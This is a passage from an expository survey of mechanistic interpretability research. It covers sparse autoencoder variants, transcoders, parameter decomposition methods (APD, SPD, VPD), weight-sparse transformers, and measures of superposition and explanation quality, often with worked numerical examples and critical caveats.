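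Tree SAEs reportedly find far more coherent parent-child pairs than other autoencoders and match or outperform them on absorption, splitting and reconstruction. The comparison of pairs somewhat favours Tree SAEs because it measures properties they were built to produce. The nested loss should also encourage hedging in the top layer. Another limitation is that each child has only one parent, even though "short" belongs under both "starts with S" and "adjective".

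Jin and colleagues keep the ordinary structure and add a penalty that looks at many inputs together. For two latents with similar directions, it is

√(sum of z₁² over the inputs) + √(sum of z₂² over the inputs)

Without absorption, the general latent is active at strength 1 on 25 inputs and the specific latent at strength 1 on 5, so the penalty is √25 + √5 = 7.2. With full absorption, the general latent is active on only 20 inputs and the specific latent has strength √2 on 5, so the penalty is √20 + √10 = 7.6. This penalty therefore favours keeping the latents separate, whereas penalising the sum of activations favours absorption. This holds only if the general feature occurs alone more often than it occurs with the specific one.

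A little absorption can lower the penalty even when full absorption raises it. In this example, the penalty starts to rise only once the specific latent has taken over about a third of the general feature. For the typical pair in Jin and colleagues' trained autoencoders, it starts to rise at about a tenth. Of the 4,555 pairs of latents with absorption that they checked, 88.1% met a slightly stricter version of this condition.

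The penalty would merge unrelated features if it applied to all pairs of latents. Jin and colleagues therefore compare each latent only with its nearest neighbour and multiply the penalty by the square of the cosine similarity between the two. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. But the weighting may miss cases like "short", whose latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. If its similarity to the main latent is equally low, the penalty would be multiplied by only about 0.014. The penalty could also merge features that are similar but distinct.

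All three methods still choose their parts by how well they describe activations, whereas parameter decomposition looks for parts in the network's weights.

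## Can a network's computation be described with few, simple parts?

A dictionary can describe the activations of two neighbouring layers without describing how one layer produces the other. Suppose that each layer represents 1,000 features and that a typical input activates 20 of them in each. Two lists of 20 entries then describe the activations for that input. A description of the computation also has to give the effect of every feature in the first layer on every feature in the second, which takes a table of 1,000,000 numbers. If each feature in the second layer depends on only three in the first, only 3,000 of these numbers are nonzero. If each depends on all 1,000, the description needs the full table, even if the activations are just as sparse.

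The effect of feature i in one layer on feature j in the next is roughly eⱼ · Wdᵢ, where W is the weight matrix between the layers, dᵢ is the direction of feature i in the first layer, and eⱼ is the direction that measures feature j in the second. In superposition, feature directions overlap, so almost all of these products tend to be nonzero, including those between unrelated features. Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao of OpenAI distinguishes sparse activations from sparse circuits, in which few features interact.

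Researchers have tried to get a computation with few, simple parts either by decomposing the weights of a trained network or by training a network with few connections.

### Transcoders

A transformer block consists of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. A transcoder is a small network with the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reproducing the input. Each latent therefore describes a step of computation, in which it detects one pattern and adds one direction to the output. A latent in a per-layer transcoder contributes to the output of one layer, while a latent in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

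A transcoder replaces a layer with a simpler function, which may produce the same outputs by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model of yes-or-no logic, where the true steps are known. The transcoder can turn a circuit with several steps into a sum of single-step circuits that behave the same way. For example, a network might compute "a and b" in one layer and combine the result with c in the next. A single latent, ReLU(a + b + c − 2), gives the same answer in one step, so the description omits the intermediate result.

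Transcoders are also prone to feature splitting, even when a layer only multiplies every input by the same matrix.

### Parts that add up to the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which divides the weights themselves. It treats all the weights of a network as one long list θ and looks for lists of the same length that add up to it:

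θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Each P is a parameter component. Braun and colleagues derive three requirements for the components from the minimum description length principle. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning it has low rank and involves few layers.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ, and its output is u multiplied by the dot product of v and the input. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, describing a rank-one matrix takes 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers, while a full-rank matrix takes 768 × 768 = 589,824.

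No single requirement is enough. If the whole network is one component, that component equals the original weights and is all that any input needs, but it isn't simple. If each weight is its own component, the components add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, but most inputs need nearly all of them.

The toy model with five features in two dimensions shows how the requirements work together. Its weight matrix W has one column for each feature. Because W has rank two, two rank-one matrices can sum to it, but nearly every input that contains any feature needs both. Five matrices that each keep one column of W also sum to it, and an input needs only the matrices for the features it contains. If each feature is present 10% of the time, an input needs an average of 0.5 parts when W is split into five, compared with about 0.8 when it is split into two. APD found the five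 columns, though its parts were about 10% too short.

A component can also span several layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that uses neurons scattered over many layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that a single list of weights still implements this fact, and that setting the list to zero should change nothing on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

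APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the k most influential, and trains the components so that those k alone reproduce the original network's output. A second loss term penalises the difference between the components' sum and the original weights, and a third penalises the approximate rank of the active components. In three toy models, the method recovered parts that closely matched what Braun and colleagues took to be the true mechanisms. But each component is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components for a network with 28 million weights would contain 28 billion numbers. The researcher must also choose k in advance, and APD worked only for a narrow range of settings.

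### Removing parts at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems with a method called SPD, which divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. These take far less memory than full components. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can separate computations in superposition. A mechanism that needs several ranks or layers appears as several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

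SPD replaces the fixed k with a prediction of which subcomponents the network can do without. A small network assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and requires the network's output to stay the same. If g is 1, the subcomponent always keeps its full strength. If g is 0, it can have any strength from zero to full. A penalty on g pushes as many importances as possible towards zero.

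Giving the unimportant subcomponents random strengths tests more than switching them all off together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only tests joint removal might classify both as unimportant. But removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so SPD has to count both as important.

The requirement that subcomponents add up to the original weights also limits splitting. Suppose a layer in the five-feature model passes its two numbers on unchanged, so its weight matrix is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. A transcoder could describe this layer with five latents, one for each feature. The corresponding weight matrices are dᵢdᵢᵀ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. If the directions form a regular pentagon, these matrices add up to 2.5 times the identity. Scaling each one by 0.4 makes the sum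 equal the identity, but then a single matrix passes on only 40% of its own feature. The network needs the whole identity matrix on every input, and the shortest description of that matrix uses two subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this case. With 20 subcomponents available for each matrix, SPD used five for the features and two for the identity layer. It also used the expected number when the model had 40 features and ten dimensions. APD didn't find the right parts in this test. In the original toy models, SPD's parts for the features had almost exactly the right direction and length.

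Another toy model had to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons. SPD split the neurons' input weights into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It split their output weights into 50 subcomponents that were active together, so they appear to form a single component of rank 50. APD had split the output weights into about 100 separate parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues now think was an error caused by a bad choice of k.

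This correction weakens the claim that the methods recover known mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were originally unsure what the true parts of the outgoing matrix were, so the decomposition was part of the evidence for what those parts are. SPD's results also depend on its settings. When the penalty on importance was too strong, SPD split the outgoing weights into about one part for each function, much as APD had. But the output errors were also high, which would have given a researcher some warning.

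### Adversarial ablation

Random ablation can miss rare but harmful combinations. If the output goes wrong only when 20 particular subcomponents are all below half strength, random values between 0 and 1 produce this combination about once in a million attempts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore adds a search for the worst combinations. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses gradients to find the strengths that change the output most, and trains the decomposition to withstand them. The search can weaken a subcomponent only as far as its causal importance allows.

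VPD also differs in treating the part of the original matrix that the subcomponents fail to reproduce as a separate component, so the components always add up exactly to the matrix. This leftover component always has an importance of zero, which means the output should stay the same with or without it.

A rank-one subcomponent can still combine unrelated computations. If two of them add the same direction u to the output, their sum is

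uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which also has rank one. If the two computations never occur on the same input, the number of important subcomponents per input is the same whether they are merged or separate. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a toy network in which 64 small circuits form groups of eight that could all merge in this way.

VPD discourages such merging with a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important. If a subcomponent is fully important at f of the N token positions in a batch and unimportant elsewhere, the penalty is

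(f / N) × log₂(1 + f)

Splitting it into two subcomponents, each used at half of these positions, lowers the penalty to (f / N) × log₂(1 + f/2), which is about one bit less per use. Separating eight equally common circuits lowers the penalty by about three bits per use.

Bushnaq and colleagues motivate the penalty with information theory. The logarithm is roughly the number of bits that someone who knows only that a given subcomponent is in use would still need to identify the position. Fewer bits are needed when the subcomponent has a narrow role. Minimising this penalty is not the same as minimising the length of a message, because an ordinary code uses more bits to point to a rarer entry. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the penalty worked well enough, but they aren't confident that it is the best choice.

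### Decomposing a language model

Researchers applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to and from activations. They allocated 38,912 subcomponents to its 24 weight matrices. Only 9,972 were used in the end, and an average token needed 205 of these, or 2.1%.

This description is short for a single token but not for the whole model. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to specify in an attention layer and 3,840 in an MLP layer, so all 9,972 take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with the model's 28 million original weights. The 205 subcomponents needed for one token take about 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the original weight count.

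The selected subcomponents also predict text less accurately than the full model. The table's last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss as the subcomponents.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
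| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The figure of 205 subcomponents per token corresponds to the fourth row. With only those subcomponents, the model performs about as well as it did after 12% of its training. This is close to the 10% for GPT-4 when the 16-million-latent autoencoder replaces one layer's activations, even though the decomposition here covers every layer. But the two models differ so much in size that the comparison is only weak evidence about which method is better.

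The decomposition also fails the strict version of its own test. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations and 25 after 160 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents still matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that robustness to every possible attack may not be desirable, but they don't claim to have reached enough robustness to settle whether the parts are the right ones.

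Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. With the same number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder under three ways of counting parts. This comparison favoured VPD because VPD is optimised for the model's final output, whereas transcoders are usually trained to match each layer separately. When the methods were compared under the same objectives, VPD no longer did better in every case. Its results depended less than the transcoders' on whether training and testing used the same objective.

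The difference in splitting was clearer. When the number of available subcomponents increased eightfold, VPD kept using between 6,500 and 7,000, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. (This count includes only subcomponents active at least once in a million tokens. The figure of 9,972 used a different criterion.) Transcoders used nearly all of their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. This suggests that the number of parts VPD finds doesn't depend on the dictionary size the researcher picks. But stronger or weaker penalties could still change the number, so the result doesn't establish that the network has about 7,000 mechanisms.

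To compare how easy VPD's subcomponents and transcoders' latents are to interpret, researchers showed a language model five texts and asked it to pick the one that didn't activate a given subcomponent or latent. Subcomponents scored about as well as latents of layer-by-layer transcoders and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, which had added many weakly related texts.

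### One behaviour across several heads

VPD can also decompose attention layers, which transcoders for MLP layers leave out. An attention layer has several heads, each of which decides how much a token should draw on each earlier token. It computes a query from the current token's activation x and a key from the earlier token's activation y, and their dot product is the attention score. If the query matrix is a sum of subcomponents u_c v_cᵀ and the key matrix a sum of subcomponents w_d t_dᵀ, the score is

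score = sum over all pairs (c, d) of (v_c · x)(u_c · w_d)(t_d · y)

The first factor measures how strongly the current token activates the query subcomponent, and the last measures how strongly the earlier token activates the key subcomponent. The middle factor measures how strongly the two subcomponents interact. In this model it also depends on the distance between the tokens and on the head.

The second layer of the model has a head that attends mostly to the previous token. Researchers usually call this a previous-token head and treat it as the unit that performs the behaviour, but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. VPD found 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use in this layer, which form 720 query-key pairs. One pair interacts strongly at short distances in several heads, and both of its subcomponents are important on more than 96% of tokens.

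Bushnaq and colleagues found that removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect. Subtracting the pair's contribution to the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been substantial. A single pair of rank-one matrices therefore explains behaviour that a head-by-head description would list several times.

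Other subcomponents have narrower roles. One in the key matrix is active on the word "it", and one in the query matrix is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs. These examples come from one small model, and the previous-token pattern is among the simplest behaviours in language models. But they show that decomposing the weights can reveal a shared part where the architecture suggests separate ones.

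### Training with few connections

The alternative is to train a network whose weights are easier to describe. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activity to about a quarter of the neurons and channels at a time.

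Transformer layers pass information on by adding to a shared list of numbers for each token. Each position in the list is called a channel. With so few weights, a neuron can take input from only a few channels and add to only a few. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up many connections, so the network is less likely to do it. The model also has a separate, non-sparse table with an entry for every pair of tokens. It records which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to.

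To measure how simple the computation is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer takes input from a channel or adds to it. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The search learns which nodes to keep and freezes all others at their average activation. They measured interpretability by the average number of edges over the tasks, where fewer is better.

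Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with similar pretraining loss. Freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the network relies on them.

Part of the 16-fold difference comes from how the measure works. In a dense model, 50 nodes that feed into 50 others have 2,500 edges, because nearly every weight is nonzero. A sparse model with the same 100 nodes could have far fewer edges. The measure also counts single neurons and channels, so a computation that is compact only along other directions, such as the pair of subcomponents behind previous-token attention, would look large.

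Ordinary models may also be easier to break into simple parts than researchers working on sparse autoencoders often assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of language models describe circuits as sparsely as autoencoder latents do. That would make a dense model's own neurons a stronger alternative to both routes.

### Two circuits

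The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark and serves as the key, so a later attention head can find the mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The head copies this value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The neurons and attention channels in the circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so more than a fifth of their connections serve this task.

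Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. But the average depends on length as well as nesting depth. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the model should fail on long nested lists.

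Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction in the unpruned sparse model and found the same failure in dense models of similar capability. This supports the explanation more strongly than the circuit's small size does, because the researchers hadn't used the failure to develop the explanation. The complete circuit is much more complicated than the summary. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts omitted from the summary have another 1,217.

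### The capability–interpretability frontier

If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Changing the number of nonzero weights moves a model along a frontier of the best combinations of circuit size and loss.

If a wider model has the same number of nonzero weights as a narrower one, it predicts better and has smaller circuits, since each neuron or channel has fewer connections. But the wider model takes more bits to describe, because the description also has to specify where the nonzero weights are. Specifying the positions of a million nonzero weights takes about 8 bits per weight when there are 100 million possible positions, and about 11 when there are a billion. Some of the larger model's expressiveness therefore comes from information in the pattern of its connections.

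The improvement has not yet extended to large models. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models with the same capability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying complete blocks of numbers, and they can't skip a block because it has zeros scattered through it. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that handle irregular patterns perform about one sixteenth as many operations per second as those for dense blocks. Better training methods could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect these sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

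### Are the sparse circuits faithful?

Freezing the other nodes at their averages is a fairly weak test of a circuit. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with any value it takes on ordinary text and check that the model still gives the same answer. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits don't fully pass such tests. They also rescale the pruned circuit's outputs before measuring its loss, and say it is unclear whether this is generally justified.

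Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results and presented evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect what the models compute. A search for the smallest subset of nodes that can do a task may find one that works when everything else is frozen, even if the full network does the task partly in another way. The weights are exact, so this casts doubt on the extracted circuits but not on the fact that the model has few connections. The successful prediction about long lists is independent evidence that the bracket circuit reflects what the model computes.

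### Can single weights be interpreted?

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters in any text. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for identifying those tokens, each as a short Python function. For example, one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues matters at the words "import" and "from".

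They scored each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose that removing the weight increases the loss by 100 units. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss by 90 units and restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss by 15, the score is 85%, the lower of 90% and 100% − 15%. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version repeats the test on ten samples of new text and requires a reliably high average.

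| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These rates cover nonzero weights in MLP layers. The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparsity helps. The drop from the first column to the second shows why testing on new text matters, since nearly all the apparent successes in dense models came from rules that fit only the original sample.

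Most of the nonzero weights in sparse models still have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of all weights have an explanation if zeros count as explained. In a model where 99% of the weights are zero, that share would be at least 99% even if nobody could interpret a single nonzero weight. It therefore measures how sparse the model is rather than how well people understand its nonzero weights.

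Changing the language model that writes the rules also shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but left the order of the four models unchanged. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so they miss weights that respond to meaning or to much earlier text. A good rule describes when a weight matters but not what it does. For dense models, a single weight is probably the wrong unit to study, because removing one rarely changes the predictions much. Scoring VPD's subcomponents the same way would be a fairer comparison.

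### Describing a model or making another

Parameter decomposition describes an existing model, so an incomplete description leaves the model's performance unchanged, and researchers can measure what the description misses. Weight-sparse training instead produces a different model whose connections need no decomposition, but this simplicity reduces the model's own performance. The 12% of training that VPD's selected subcomponents recover reflects how complete the description is, so it is not directly comparable to the 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in computation for sparse models.

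Sparse models are useful for understanding dense ones only if both compute things in similar ways. Both fail on long lists, and the same tokens tend to be hard for both, which suggests that they do. Gao and colleagues tested this directly by training a sparse model together with bridges, maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back.

They then changed one channel that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They made a similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, but the effect was weaker. Both tests used a small dense model with four layers, and each involved only one channel. A harder test would be to translate a whole circuit and check whether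 removing it from the dense model disables the circuit's task while leaving others intact.

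## Do the measures of compactness and expressiveness agree?

All sensible measures agree if a layer gives every feature its own perpendicular direction, because the number of features then equals the number of dimensions and a decoder can read every feature. When directions overlap, the measures disagree because some count dimensions, some count readable features and others count bits. Measures of a researcher's description of the network can also be high when the description doesn't match the network.

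### How much of a dimension does a feature get?

Feature capacity measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. The three colour directions, 120 degrees apart in a plane, have length one and overlap by −1/2, so each has a capacity of

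1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) that the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In the pentagon, each of the five features has a capacity of 2/5, and the total is again 2. We therefore can't tell from total capacity whether a plane holds three features or five.

Capacity also leaves out how often features are active and whether their overlap is positive or negative. Shi and colleagues propose two measures that account for both. The packing degree is the number of overlapping features that a decoder can read to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. The superposition benefit is the reduction in squared error compared with the best code that uses only perpendicular directions in the same number of dimensions.

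The table applies these measures to three ways of handling two features in one dimension. Each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, and counts as readable if the decoder explains at least 95% of its variance. The last two columns allow any decoder.

| Code | Total capacity | Readable, linear decoder | Readable, any decoder | Packing degree | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
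| Opposite directions | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.0097 |
| Same direction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one feature stored | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three codes have the same total capacity, but a decoder can read both features only from the first. If the two features share one direction, either one produces the same activation, so no decoder can explain more than half of either feature's variance.

The packing degree is also incomplete, because it counts only features that overlap. It is 0 for the last code, even though one feature is perfectly readable, and it would be 0 for a layer with 768 perpendicular features. It also depends on the required accuracy. The best decoder explains 99.0% of the variance for the opposite pair, so requiring 99.5% would lower the pair's packing degree from 2 to 0.

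### Counting features by entropy

Capacity, packing degree and benefit all require the true feature directions, which researchers don't have for a language model. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features from a sparse autoencoder instead. They add up each latent's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives the latent's share pᵢ. The number of effective features is then

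F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If four latents have equal shares of the activity, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is 2.6. A layer with N neurons counts as being in superposition if F/N is above 1.

F is better understood as a measure of how evenly the activity is spread over the latents than as a count of neurons. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but this doesn't follow from the entropy. Four independent features need four dimensions to avoid interference, however unequal their shares are. The formula also doesn't include the latents' directions, so it gives the same result whether they are perpendicular or overlap heavily.

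In a test on 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons, the count, F, computed from autoencoders with 40 latents correlated at 0.94 with reference values from the toy models' own weights. On small networks with 64 hidden neurons, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, as long as the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a penalty ten times weaker, F kept rising, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. For example, if one of four equally active latents splits into two equal halves, F rises from 4 to 4.8 although the network hasn't changed. They therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not treating F as a literal count.

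The most convincing evidence that F can track a real limit on compression comes from transformers that reverse a sequence. A compiled version used 45 dimensions but had only about 12 effective features. Compressing it to roughly 12 dimensions raised F/N to about 1, and further compression made the model fail. In another experiment on addition modulo 53, F fell sharply when the network stopped memorising answers and began to generalise.

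With dropout, counting features per neuron can give a different result from counting features per layer. Earlier work found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, but Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the number of effective features by up to half. They suggest that the network spreads each feature over several neurons because dropout randomly removes some of them, which leaves room for fewer features.

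For one MLP layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active on some inputs. The paper gives their effective number as 5,600 in one place and as 10,000 (20 times the number of neurons) in another. Either figure would mean heavy superposition if the latents matched the network's features, but the calculation doesn't test whether they do.

The same caution applies to the results on adversarial training. On two-class image tasks, adversarial training raised the number of effective features by up to 100%, while on ten-class tasks it lowered the number by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain effective features and narrower ones to lose them. These results contradict the idea, supported by Gorton and Lewis's findings and Elimadi's toy models, that adversarial training always reduces superposition. But a sparse autoencoder's squared error grows with the square of the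 activations' size, while its sparsity penalty grows only linearly. If adversarial training makes activations larger, the same penalty becomes weaker relative to the error, and the count can rise for that reason alone.

### Complexity and faithfulness

Gauderis and colleagues judge a researcher's description by its complexity and faithfulness, and they divide complexity into two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to specify the network's components and the connections between them. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to relate those components to concepts a particular reader understands.

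Smaller components are simpler but need more wiring. A function of 20 yes-or-no inputs, described as a single component, needs a table of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 one-bit answers. If 19 two-input gates can compute the same function, each gate needs 4 bits for its table and about 11 bits to specify where its inputs come from, so the whole description takes about 19 × 15 = 285 bits.

Most functions have no such short construction. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that networks of moderate size can approximate the functions that do have one, including every function a computer can compute efficiently. This makes it plausible that trained networks have short descriptions, but it doesn't guarantee that a researcher can find such a description or that the network follows the steps it describes.

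Gauderis and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of faithfulness. A description is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the network's outputs. Compositional faithfulness is stricter and requires that a reader can reconstruct what each component does to within a tolerance ε. They write that accurate components necessarily add up to an accurate account of the whole. This is true if the components have no error, but errors within the tolerance can grow from one step to the next. Suppose each of ten steps adds an error of 0.01 and doubles the error it receives. The final error is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, which can make the whole description useless even though each step is described accurately.

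### Compact proofs

A proof about the whole network accounts for this accumulation of errors. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging an explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a short proof and a tight bound (one close to the true accuracy).

They studied small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A proof that uses an explanation of the network, for example that its attention favours larger numbers, can cover many inputs at once. But it has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out, so its bound on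 accuracy is usually looser.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was small errors with no apparent structure. These errors may largely cancel on actual inputs, but without a description of them, a proof has to add up their sizes as if none cancelled.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later applied the method to networks that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful bound from earlier researchers' explanations of such networks.

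Proof length and description length can rank explanations in opposite ways. The strategy "try every input" has the shortest description but gives the longest proof, because it takes only a few words to state and millions of steps to carry out. The accuracy measures also differ, since reconstruction error is an average over typical inputs, on which errors can cancel, while a proof must guarantee accuracy.

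### What reconstruction error misses

Reconstruction error, one axis of the reconstruction-sparsity frontier, gives more weight to directions with more variance, whether or not they affect what the network does. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Braun and colleagues' 2024 work, in which a standard sparse autoencoder used 593 latents for one high-variance direction that had no effect on the output after the first position in the text. An autoencoder trained to preserve the network's output used only two.

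A component with little of the variance can also affect a model's answers more than the rest does. In a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, also described by Shi and colleagues, one component of the vectors for various concepts contained only about 6% to 7% of their variance. Swapping this component for another concept's put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers swapped the remainder instead. The study used proprietary models, and no replication has appeared.

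Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, measures how well reconstructions preserve information for linear readouts, which here are linear probes with a penalty on large weights. Deshpande fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, and calls the difference between their predictions decoder distortion.

Two reconstructions with the same error and the same L0 can preserve different readouts. Suppose the original activations for two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Autoencoder A returns (1.5, 0) for the first input and gets the second right, while autoencoder B gets the first right and returns (0, 1.5) for the second. Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per input, but A distorts readouts about the first input, while B distorts readouts about the second.

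Dropping a low-variance direction can also be much worse for readouts than the reconstruction error suggests. In a simplified case where the code is limited only in its number of dimensions, dropping a direction with total squared size v adds v to the error. Its cost to readouts, summed over all independent targets, is

(v / (v + r))²

where r reflects how strongly the readout penalises large weights. With r = 1, dropping a direction with v = 100 costs 100 in error and 0.98 in readouts, and dropping one with v = 4 costs 4 and 0.64. The first direction matters 25 times as much for the error but only about 1.5 times as much for readouts. Both measures would still drop the smallest directions first in this case, so any difference in that order has to come from something the simplification leaves out, such as sparsity or targets of unequal importance.

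Deshpande added decoder distortion to the training loss of autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small. In three pairs of runs, the new loss reduced the distortion, averaged over many targets, by 10.6% to 11.4%, with slightly lower reconstruction error and nearly the same L0. The new autoencoder did clearly better on 67% to 69% of randomly chosen targets, and the standard one did clearly better on 9% to 10%.

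Preserving readouts had mixed effects on other measures. When the reconstructions replaced GPT-2's activations, the model's predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original than with the standard autoencoders. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task where the model has to name the right person in a sentence. In a similar pair of autoencoders for Pythia-160M, probes using five latents also recognised concepts slightly less well with the one that preserved readouts.

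These results are compatible because a new readout can adapt to the reconstruction, while the network's later layers are fixed. For example, rotating all activations in the same way leaves decoder distortion at zero because a new readout can undo the rotation, but the original network would receive the wrong inputs and probably fail. One experiment covers one layer of one small model and the other covers a single pair, so they show that the measures can diverge, but not how often.

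### Nearly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested whether low error means that an autoencoder has found the true features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, one for each feature, with an average of 20 features active at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

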